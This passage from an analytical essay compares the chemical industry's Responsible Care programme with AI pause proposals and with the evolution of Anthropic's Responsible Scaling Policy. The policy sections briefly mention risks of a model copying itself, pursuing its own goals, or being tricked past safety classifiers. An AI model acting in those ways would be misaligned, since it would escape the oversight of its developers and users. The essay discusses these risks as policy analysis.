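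To put invented numbers on this, take a group of Louisiana plants whose owners face strict rules elsewhere, and a similar group whose owners do not. Say that 60% of the first group and 20% of the second belong to the programme, and that the first group emits 4 tonnes less per plant on average. The effect of membership is then

difference in emissions ÷ difference in membership = −4 ÷ (0.60 − 0.20) = −10 tonnes per plant.

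The division is necessary because the rules changed membership at only 40% of the plants, and those plants must account for the whole difference. The estimate applies to companies whose decision to join could be changed by the rules, and gives little information about those that would have joined or stayed out regardless.

The method fails if the instrument affects pollution other than through Responsible Care. If Dow's engineers learn how to cut pollution in New Jersey and use the same methods in Louisiana, pollution there will fall even if Responsible Care does nothing. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had to assume that such learning was negligible. They checked whether several instruments gave compatible answers, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because instruments that share a flaw can give the same wrong answer.

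### The effect on pollution

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought King and Lenox's results were hard to interpret. They objected that the simple comparison was open to selection bias and that the comparison of companies with themselves over time relied on too few changes of membership. They also distrusted the reported changes in production that King and Lenox had used to estimate plant size in earlier years, because a plant whose output fell to 80% of the previous year's might enter 0.8, 8 or 80 on the form.

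A working paper tracked 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 companies from 1988 to 2001. Before correction for which companies chose to join, membership was associated with about 20% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. After the correction, the figure was between 3% and 5% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the apparent harm therefore came from the kind of company that joined. Plausible effects ranged from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, which left little room for the improvement members had promised.

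The version they published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies, was less favourable to the programme. It estimated that members' toxicity-weighted pollution was 15.9% higher than that of statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would offset nearly four years of decline. The large change between the two versions is a reason not to rely on the exact figure. But both versions, like King and Lenox's study, found no detectable reduction in pollution from membership.

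King and Lenox describe membership as a kind of insurance, which might lead a company that has pledged to pollute less to pollute more. After an accident or a lawsuit, a member could point to the programme as proof that it had followed accepted practice, so it has less to fear from its critics and may make less effort. This is moral hazard, an effect of the programme itself. It differs from adverse selection, in which companies with poor records join to hide among better ones. Adverse selection makes members look worse even if the programme changes no one's conduct.

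### Fewer accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a different result for industrial accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they studied 2,963 plants belonging to 1,867 companies between 1988 and 2001. They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one worker or put three in hospital.

Members again had more accidents in the raw figures, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12 at other plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of a company's toxic emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants as an instrument for membership. The law already required companies to cut these pollutants, so joining Responsible Care added less to the costs of companies with a higher share. They argued that the required equipment, which cleans air before it leaves a plant, has little to do with whether a pressure vessel explodes.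 With this correction, they estimated that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69%.

That estimate is less secure than it sounds. It was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually prefer, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. It also implies that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 a year without the programme, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. For a narrower class of accidents, those involving leaks, fires, explosions or breaches related to the programme's codes, the estimated rate without the programme was 6.70. The rate for some accidents cannot be higher than the rate for all of them, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

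Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also matched members' plants with non-members' plants that had similar recorded characteristics, and found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Matching cannot correct for unrecorded differences, so this estimate does not replace the first. But the smaller figure is easier to believe, and it still amounts to about four serious accidents avoided each year at members' plants.

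The programme reduced accidents but not pollution, which Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute to differences in what the two improvements cost companies and how companies benefit from them. Much of accident prevention consists of paying attention. A chief executive who has to sign a safety report and face other chief executives at a regional meeting is more likely to ask what is going wrong, and workers have their own reasons to cooperate. Fewer accidents also mean lower insurance and liability costs. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment or a redesigned process, and a company may earn nothing from reducing pollution from a chemical that the law does not restrict.

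On this account, the signature and the meetings were enough to make companies do what was cheap and already in their interest, but not to make them buy expensive equipment for other people's benefit. The explanation is plausible, though some of the contrast may come from the different instruments in the two studies. If both results are right, Responsible Care was at best symbolic for pollution but effective for accidents, so a critic who calls a commitment symbolic has to say which outcome it fails to change.

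### Surveillance and early joiners

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs explicit penalties and informed outsiders to apply them. They contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another's plants. The institute had twice given its findings to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. But the nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition, so the institute's success may not be due entirely to the regulator.

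Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, offer broader evidence on the regulator's role. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. These results are compatible because frequent inspections make neglect risky for as long as they continue, whereas a company that signs to escape a particular penalty may lose interest once the threat has passed.

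Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Self-policing therefore worked worst at the facilities that most needed to improve, and Short and Toffel concluded that it could not replace enforcement that deters violations.

When a company joins may also matter. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied Climate Challenge, an agreement between American electric utilities and the Department of Energy to limit greenhouse gases. Each utility chose its own target and reported its own progress. It faced no penalty for missing the target and could leave at any time. The industry's trade association openly hoped that voluntary action would make regulation unnecessary, and the department said that it might.

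Delmas and Montes-Sancho followed 132 utilities from 1995 to 2000 and found no significant overall difference in emission cuts between participants and non-participants. Utilities that joined at the launch ceremony in March 1995 did cut their emissions more than non-participants, but those that joined later did not. By then, staying out had become embarrassing. Nine months after the launch, a campaigning organisation put the utility Virginia Power on a list of the worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. A utility could answer such criticism by signing, without changing how it generated electricity.

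The early joiners were also under more political pressure in their home states, had closer ties to the trade association and had already invested more in environmental improvements. They may have already decided to cut emissions before they joined. Early joining therefore helps predict which participants will act, but it is weaker evidence that the programme made them act.

### Outside certification

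The chemical industry eventually changed the feature of Responsible Care that critics had attacked most, and from 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an independent auditor. When the Duke Chronicle reported Lenox's findings in 2002, Terry Yosie of the American Chemistry Council replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. He also cited praise for Responsible Care at that year's United Nations summit in Johannesburg. The praise was evidence of a better reputation, which had always been an aim of the programme, but not of cleaner plants. His point about the codes was stronger, because the studies had measured a version of the programme that was about to be replaced.

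In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance and rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. According to King, a federal report credited his research with Lenox for directly helping Responsible Care to achieve its promise, but this credit is not evidence that the reform worked.

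*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* tests the reform by comparing accidents at members' and non-members' facilities before and after it, from 1995 to 2010. This makes lasting differences between the groups matter less, but accidents are so rare that an effect is hard to detect. At the rate in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data, members' plants had about nine serious accidents a year. If certification prevented a quarter of them, the five-year total would fall from about 45 to 34, a difference that chance could easily produce. Emissions are easier to measure because plants report them every year.

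## Calls to pause AI since 2023 and the charge of optimisation bias

The chemical companies in Responsible Care promised to change their own conduct. Most of the people who called for a pause in AI development in March 2023 did not run AI companies and were asking others to stop, so their appeal has to be judged by whether it changed what others did.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. Governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared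 safety protocols for independent auditors to check. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm and public money for safety research. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

### Objections in 2023

Josh Bernoff, a writer and former technology analyst, predicted in *Don't be fooled. The call to pause AI research is purely symbolic* that the letter calling for a pause would produce only publicity. He expected that Google, Microsoft and Apple would not pause on their own, investors would not abandon the hottest field in technology, and American legislators would not give up a lead over other countries. No senior executive of a leading AI company had signed. Bernoff also complained that much of the letter described what should happen without naming anyone who should do it. He thought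 the list of proposed regulations was the most useful part, but expected no action until an AI system caused a disaster.

*Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023), an article in Fortune, collected several other objections to the letter. Tim Hwang, the head of a regulatory-data company, thought the letter's concerns were valid but said it was impractical to tell an entire industry to stop making money. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected that a pause would do nothing about existing harms, such as leaks of personal data. Emily Bender, a linguist, said the letter's hype helped companies sell their products. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, called the moratorium a terrible idea because only governments could enforce it, and they would be halting a technology they did not understand. Unlike Bernoff, who was sure there would be no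 pause, Ng worried that governments might impose one.

Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* raised both worries. It called a nationwide halt "legally dubious, unenforceable, and easily circumvented", and added that the halt would put the United States at a disadvantage because it would have no force abroad.

At least one supporter, Zvi, agreed that the pause was mainly symbolic. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, he valued the six months almost entirely as a symbol and for the groundwork and precedents they would provide. He and Bernoff disagreed less about the letter's immediate effects than about whether a symbolic step can lead to anything later.

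### No pause, but some influence

Bernoff was right about the pause. Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, conceded in the anniversary assessment *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had not paused and, if anything, had sped up.

In April 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. Read literally, this was part of what the pause letter asked for, but Altman did not present it as a response to the letter, which he criticised for lacking technical detail. If OpenAI would have waited anyway, an observer who credited the letter with the delay would be mistaken.

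Six months after publication, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said he had mainly wanted to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He credited the letter with prompting Senate hearings and making politicians more willing to ask questions. Tegmark may have described a more modest aim because the pause had not happened, but he may also have asked for more than he expected to get. Either way, the letter could have changed opinion or policy without stopping any training runs.

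The evidence that the letter changed public opinion is weak. Tegmark cited a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, and described this as a change since the letter. A poll taken afterwards cannot show a change unless someone asked a comparable question beforehand. Even with an earlier poll, the change could have been due to ChatGPT, which had introduced millions of people to the technology a few months before the letter.

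*Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports a survey in which 59% of 2,407 paid American respondents supported "the Pause letters". The paper uses that name for both the March letter and a later statement from the Center for AI Safety, which compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not ask for a pause. The figure is therefore poor evidence of support for a pause. The paper also attributes to Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, the criticism that some prominent signatories could have paused development themselves, but the shared name makes it unclear which signatories are meant. The criticism fits the later statement better, since the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it.

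Signatures do not reliably measure agreement either. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of the experts who signed the March letter, cautioned that the signatories may not have agreed with it as fully as readers assumed.

The evidence of an effect on policy is better, and most of it comes from Europe. In April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) working on the European Union's AI Act published a joint statement that cited the letter. They disagreed with its "more alarmist statements" but accepted its core message that AI needed significant political attention. They said they were determined to add rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and called for a global summit. The final act included rules for such models, and Britain held a summit that November.

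In this case, lawmakers cited the letter when they announced what they would put in a law. But they also cited recent advances in AI and the public's access to them, and member states' governments had already proposed provisions on general-purpose AI in December 2022. The letter probably added urgency to work already under way, but how much is unclear, because ChatGPT's success would have put pressure on the negotiators anyway.

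Aguirre's anniversary list is weaker evidence of the letter's effects. It includes the British summit, the AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers to share safety test results with the government. All three came after the letter, but timing alone doesn't show that the letter led to them. President Trump rescinded the executive order soon after taking office, as Salib notes in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025).

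Before the British summit, Aguirre told Axios that it was now the best chance of slowing AI development (*The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, 2023). The 28 countries that signed the summit's declaration agreed to cooperate on safe development, but did not agree to slow down.

### Whether to save a pause for later

By 2026 the AI companies themselves were discussing slowdowns, and people who agreed that a pause might be necessary were arguing about when it should happen.

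The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated this as a calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), considering only the interests of people alive now. If superintelligence is delayed, some of them will die of ordinary causes while waiting for medical advances it might bring. But delay can also benefit them if researchers use the time to make a catastrophe less likely.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the two trade off. Suppose 1% of people die each year, and superintelligence built today would have an 80% chance of turning out well. Someone who waits a year has a 99% chance of still being alive to benefit. Waiting improves that person's prospects only if the chance of success rises above

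0.80 ÷ 0.99 = 0.808.

A pause is therefore worth extending as long as safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.8 percentage points a year. Bostrom expects that work to go fastest once researchers have the advanced system to work with. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best plan was to develop the system quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The answer changes greatly if future generations are also counted. A catastrophe that ended humanity would prevent all of them from existing, so even a small reduction in its probability could justify a long delay.

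Some also argue for waiting on political grounds. Carl Shulman, a researcher who takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously, said in a podcast interview published in 2024 that he had not signed the letter because he thought a pause would do much more good later, and a voluntary one now might use up the opportunity. He was more open to a binding agreement among the great powers. Others fear that an early pause with no visible benefit would make the public less willing to accept a second. Bostrom also warns that, among other risks, a national security exemption could push development into the military, or a temporary pause could become permanent.

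Katja Grace, known for her surveys of AI researchers' forecasts, answered the political case in 2026. She doubts that anyone can stop AI development at a chosen moment, since a pause would take time to arrange while the systems kept improving. She also doubts that people would recognise the right moment, and thinks that by the time everyone is confident the systems are dangerous, it will be very late to begin. She expects a first pause to make a second easier, because governments would have built the machinery for one and the public would have seen that it can control the technology.

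Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, added reasons why a pause would be harder to get once AI reached human level. Such systems would be extremely valuable, so companies would lobby harder to keep developing them. A system that could help with safety research could also help build its successor, probably more effectively, because capability progress is easier to measure. Enforcement would be harder too if one person with the latest model could do work that once took a team of specialists. Dickens acknowledged one strong counterargument, that mass unemployment might create the political will that is missing now.

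Grace's claim about repetition is the least certain of these. Governments learned how to run lockdowns in 2020, but opponents also learned how to organise against them. A first pause would make a second easier only if people came to think the first had been worthwhile.

Part of the disagreement disappears once it is clear who would pause. A company three months ahead of its rivals can stop for about three months before they catch up. It can use that lead only once, so it has good reason to wait until a pause would be most useful. A pause that binds all the leading developers does not use up anyone's lead, but it would take years to negotiate, so even people who want it to begin late have reason to ask for it now.

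### Leicht's case against an attainable pause

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in 2026 to stop the construction of new data centres, which AI companies need to train and run their largest models. Leicht, who works on international AI policy, argued in *Press Play To Continue* that even people concerned only about catastrophic risk should oppose it. He thinks a pause that Congress might pass would be worse than no pause.

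He starts from the view that AI is developing under unusually favourable conditions. Progress depends on huge data centres, which governments can track. Several private companies lead the field, so neither a single monopolist nor a state controls it. Democracies control most of the supply chain. He fears that a long interruption would let the industry re-form somewhere less favourable.

The next step in Leicht's argument is that support for a pause comes mainly from the populist left and right, who worry about jobs, energy and the power of technology companies. Safety campaigners would be a junior partner in any coalition large enough to pass a bill, and their demands would be the first their allies dropped when bargaining over its details. Politicians facing an election would take the quick domestic victory and put off the harder task of securing an enforceable international treaty. Without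 a treaty, Leicht expects chips, money and researchers to move to other countries, where the same work would resume beyond the reach of American voters. A single country that refused to join could become the new centre of development.

Defenders of radical proposals often reply that such proposals make moderate ones look reasonable. Leicht answers that this works only if moderates share the radicals' goal. In this case, moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the whole idea within hours. He would rather start with transparency rules and whistleblower protections, then build a supervised market for independent audits, and add narrow regulations where the audits show companies fall short.

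A detailed reply on a forum for AI safety researchers disputed most of these steps. It argued that a pause gives people time to improve their position and need not end the favourable conditions, and that competition among several companies may not be favourable at all, since it makes them race. The reply also predicted that American security officials would resist a one-sided pause, leading the president to veto it or negotiate an international one. According to the reply, it is odd to assume that safety campaigners would be strong enough to make a pause popular but too weak to influence its terms. The reply also raised the question of what Leicht would do under his alternative if an audit showed that a system was too dangerous to continue.

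Leicht conceded that he had not fully worked out why a pause would amount to starting again, but he still thought that an investment shock on this scale would break up the present industry. He also called it unreliable to count on officials who could delay a popular pause with years of negotiation but not stop it. He thought campaigners could be influential enough to damage their own cause but not to steer the larger movement.

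The bill did have an international element, a ban on exporting advanced chips to countries without comparable laws. Leicht replied that supply chains can move over time, and that chips already abroad would remain there. He is probably right that export controls alone could not hold for decades. But they might hold for several years, and whether that is long enough depends on what people do with the time.

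Leicht expects an attainable pause to change a great deal for the worse, which is Hirschman's perversity thesis, not a charge that the pause would be symbolic. If, for illustration, a pause under a treaty is worth 10 and a domestic one is worth −5, campaigning for a pause does good on balance only if it raises the chance of a treaty pause by more than half as much as it raises the chance of a domestic one. Leicht thinks a campaign would mostly produce the domestic version. His critics think that politicians would be willing to pause AI only if they understood the danger, and would therefore want other countries to stop too. Congress has passed neither version, so there are no results that could settle the disagreement.

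### Three meanings of optimisation bias

A campaigner might accuse Leicht of optimisation bias for rejecting the proposed pause because it falls short of a better one. In quantitative finance, the phrase usually means fitting a trading strategy too closely to past prices. It is not an established term for a fault in political reasoning. As a charge in debate, it can mean at least three things, each of which writers have described under another name.

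In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), the economist Harold Demsetz criticised the habit of rejecting whatever falls short of an ideal, which he called the nirvana approach. *Nirvana AI Governance* (Zhang, 2025) summarises his complaint that policymakers find a gap between the ideal and the real and conclude that the real arrangement is inefficient. Demsetz thought they should compare it with an alternative that could be put in place, including that alternative's costs and the imperfect people who would run it.

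Both supporters and opponents of regulation can use Demsetz's argument. Zhang uses it against people who favour regulation, because they list the failings of AI companies without showing that a government agency would do better. Salib makes a similar argument against opponents of state safety laws, although he doesn't cite Demsetz. Critics of New York's RAISE Act, which required the largest developers to publish and follow safety plans, objected to its vague terms and under-resourced enforcer. Salib replies that these objections would apply to almost any law, and that they are reasons to reject this one only if a better law is likely to be available.

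The charge does not fit Leicht well, though. He considers the proverb that the perfect is the enemy of the good, and gives a reason to think it does not apply here. If a domestic pause would move development abroad, it would be worse than no pause, and rejecting it is not perfectionism. The charge does not fit Bernoff either. He admitted that he had no better solution, but he objected that the letter would do nothing, not that it would do too little.

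Optimisation bias can also mean considering only what is measurable. In *System Error* (2021), extracted in *Time*, the Stanford academics Rob Reich, Mehran Sahami and Jeremy Weinstein describe the "optimization mindset" of technologists. People trained to look for the best solution to a precisely stated problem tend to choose goals they can express as numbers. One of their examples is Facebook, which wanted to bring people closer together but pursued user growth, even though a larger network could spread hatred and misinformation.

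Phil Tinline's *The Cult of Optimization*, published in The Ideas Letter, traces the optimisation mindset partly to George Dantzig, a mathematician at the Pentagon. In 1947 Dantzig devised a method for finding the best plan among an enormous number of possible ones, provided that someone first stated the goal as a quantity. Tinline accepts that the method works for designing aircraft or managing supplies, but he objects to people who treat a goal as unimportant because they cannot measure it.

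The 2023 letter asked for something easy to count, six months without training above a certain level, though any gain in safety over those months would have been much harder to measure. Critics who counted the pauses it obtained found none. A defender could say these critics missed the letter's effect on what politicians felt able to discuss. But an effect can be hard to measure because it is subtle or because it does not exist, so anyone who credits the letter with such an influence has to describe what would have been different without it.

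The third meaning is overrating the option that scores best. James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose three policies are each truly worth 10, and an analyst estimates their values with independent errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3. Each estimate is right on average. But the analyst picks the policy with the highest estimate, which is usually one whose error happened to be favourable. The largest of three such errors averages 0.85 standard deviations, so the winner's estimated value averages

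10 + 0.85 × 3 ≈ 12.5.

The chosen policy delivers 10, about 2.5 less than the analyst expected, even though each estimate was unbiased. This shortfall is larger when there are more options to choose from.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with the value expected beforehand, giving less weight to uncertain estimates. For example, suppose safety policies are typically worth about 8, with a standard deviation of 3. An audit requirement has an estimated value of 10 with a standard error of 1, and an international treaty has an estimated value of 14 with a standard error of 6. The weight on each estimate is the variance of the policies' true values divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance, and the rest of the weight goes to the expected value of 8. The audit requirement's estimate gets a weight of 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9, which lowers its value to 9.8. The treaty's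 gets 9 ÷ (9 + 36) = 0.2, which lowers its value to 9.2, below the audit requirement. Someone who thinks treaties typically achieve far more than other policies would start from a higher expected value for the treaty and might get the opposite ranking.

This version of the charge seems to count against campaigners who favour the most ambitious and least tested policy. It also counts against people who would save a pause for the best moment. They are choosing the date with the highest of many uncertain estimates, so it will probably turn out less valuable than they expect. Leicht's plan has the same weakness, because its last stage consists of regulations that nobody has yet chosen.

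In the first two senses, the charge of optimisation bias is about how a person thinks, just as the charge of performance is about why a person acts. Even if Leicht were a perfectionist, a moratorium might still drive the industry abroad, and rejecting his argument because of his temperament would be the genetic fallacy again. The optimizer's curse is more useful to an opponent because it comes with a correction that anyone can apply to the estimates without making a personal accusation.

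### When a small step displaces a large one

Arguments about modest proposals often come down to whether they make larger ones less likely. Suppose a small measure is worth 2 and has a 30% chance of adoption if someone proposes it. A large one is worth 10 and has a 10% chance. If a legislature could adopt both, and their benefits simply add up, proposing the small measure is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Each percentage point by which the proposal reduces the large measure's chances costs 0.1. Proposing it is therefore worthwhile unless it reduces those chances by more than

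0.6 ÷ 10 = 0.06,

or 6 percentage points, from 10% to 4%. That would be a large effect. If the large measure's chances were only 5% to begin with, the small one could not do enough damage to outweigh its benefit. So a critic who calls a strong measure politically impossible cannot also make much of the danger of displacing it.

The threshold depends heavily on the value placed on a pause. Someone who thinks a pause would prevent human extinction might value it at 100 instead of 10, which lowers the tolerable loss to 0.6 percentage points. This helps to explain why committed supporters of a pause can be suspicious of audits and transparency rules that other people see as obvious progress. It does not show that these rules displace a pause. If the rules make a pause more likely, for example by revealing how dangerous the systems are, the high value of a pause is a strong argument for them.

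The best-known experiments on crowding out concern climate policy. For *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein ran six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. They tested whether offering people a nudge, a measure that steers choices without forcing them, reduces support for a carbon tax. The nudge, which made green energy the default for households but let them opt out, did reduce support for the tax. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein suggest that it gave people false hope of solving the problem without much expense. When they played down the tax's economic cost and disclosed how little the nudge would achieve, the crowding out disappeared, and people supported the nudge as much as before.

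Given that last result, people who propose a modest safety measure may prevent much of the harm that critics fear by saying that the measure is modest.

Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz studied a closer parallel to company pledges in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). They ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, and found that modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. On this evidence, getting the last reluctant company to sign a weak pledge may improve compliance but also make a law less likely.

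Both sets of experiments measured what people said they would support, not what legislatures do. If a 10-point fall in public support lowered a bill's chance of passing by 2 points, a small measure would have to cut support for the large one by 30 points to reach the 6-point threshold. A bill one vote short of a majority might be much more sensitive to public support. The experiments also concerned energy and pollution, and people may think differently about AI. Many have not yet formed an opinion about any particular AI policy, and a first proposal might draw attention to the problem instead of appearing to solve it.

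For AI, the available evidence comes from individual bills. Salib predicted that if opponents defeated imperfect safety laws, the usual result would be worse law or none. California's governor had vetoed one such bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required the largest developers to take reasonable care against disasters and to be able to shut their models down. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but drops the shutdown requirement. Supporters of SB 1047 can point out that they waited a year for a weaker law. However, the veto did not end the effort, and the fight over SB 1047 may have made SB 53 easier to pass.

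## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, six months after the open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures (Anthropic, 2023). Scaling meant making models more capable through more computing power or better methods.

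### Thresholds and safeguards

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, adapted from the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, then its newest model, at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk that someone would deliberately cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

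Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to make its systems secure enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Before releasing the model, Anthropic had to have experts try to get dangerous help from it and fail. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4 but promised to do so before training a level 3 model.

A model might cross a threshold between tests, so Anthropic allowed a margin. It would test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method, and it aimed to design the tests so that a model would fail at a sixth of the dangerous level. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, for example, it should start failing at 100. A model that passed at 99 would be tested again at 396, still well short of 600. If a model failed before the safeguards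 were ready, Anthropic had to stop training and investigate. If the danger was real, training could not resume until the safeguards were in place.

Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause". But it kept the right to change the policy with its board's approval, after consulting an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It added that it might loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

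### Early objections and the case for conditional promises

Siméon Campos, who runs the French non-profit SaferAI, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that such policies let companies oversell their safety work and underdeliver, which is the charge of safetywashing. He objected to loosely defined thresholds and wanted companies to call the policies voluntary safety commitments so that nobody mistook them for something stronger. Words such as "substantially" and "unlikely" do let the company decide whether it has complied.

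Other critics doubted that the policy would ever cause a pause, because Anthropic could complete its list of security measures and carry on. The policy might then cost money without stopping anything. That is a good objection to calling the policy a pause, but the security measures would still be worth having.

The most serious objection was that Anthropic could rewrite the policy. If a company can withdraw a promise whenever its leaders no longer think it wise, the promise restrains them little more than their own judgement would at the time.

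In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky defended promises to pause under certain conditions. He argued that people who disagreed about the danger of AI could still agree to such promises, and he expected this broader agreement to make well-enforced regulation easier to obtain than calls for an immediate pause would. Karnofsky worked at the funder Open Philanthropy at the time, and he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company. People were still quoting *We're Not Ready* in the 2026 discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

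Conditional promises are easier to obtain partly because they postpone the disagreement. Someone who doubts that AI will ever become dangerous can agree to one without expecting to have to keep it, so his agreement is weak evidence of what he will do if the danger arrives. A legislature could still make the promise law while he expects it never to apply.

### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model was capable enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to treat such a model as though it had crossed the threshold.

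The main change for users was the addition of classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check questions and answers and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also tightened its security, for instance by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Model weights are large files, so this limit would slow down a thief trying to copy them.

The company expected the security standard to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. The classifiers add a cost every time someone uses a model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that this was close to 5% of the total cost of answering users in some models. Anthropic (2026) later described the overall cost to the company of the level 3 safeguards as reasonable.

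Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one excluded every insider with persistent access to the systems that process model weights, and anyone who could request temporary access. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that many people were more likely to gain dangerous access by tricking the released model than by obtaining stolen weights. This is plausible for the weapons threat that the safeguards addressed. But the standard no longer covered the employees best placed to steal the weights, and the late change invited suspicion that Anthropic had lowered the standard to one it could meet.

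Anthropic had already replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates in October 2024, because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, but dropped its general promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below.

Even so, the policy probably changed what Anthropic did. A company without such a rule would have had less reason to spend money on safeguards for a model that might not need them. Anthropic credits the policy with making staff treat safeguards as a condition of release, though this is the company's account of its own success. Some competitors later introduced similar classifiers, perhaps following Anthropic's example, but commercial and legal pressure might have led them to do so anyway. It is even harder to establish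 whether the classifiers prevented an attack, because such attacks are very rare.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The 2025 version had described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic had also written that if a model needed level 3 safeguards that were not ready, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". The 2026 version contains neither promise. It sets out recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

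The new version includes promises to delay, but they apply only to models that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and they depend on what competitors are doing. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

| Version | When Anthropic promised to pause or delay | Exception |
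|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Its safeguards fall behind its models | An extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Its safeguards fall behind its models | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It is clearly ahead and cannot yet show that the risk is contained, or all its close competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match | No promise to pause in other circumstances |

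Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, point out that Anthropic had introduced the broader exception for competitors in a footnote to the policy's second version. Anthropic wrote there that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". The old promise was therefore already conditional, but Anthropic started with strong safeguards that it could weaken if others were careless. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

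Anthropic kept its existing level 3 protections but weakened its commitments for future models. It had required security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the weights of the most capable models, but changed this to a recommendation to the industry. It also removed an earlier threshold, for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic had promised that when a model reached that threshold, it would explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level.

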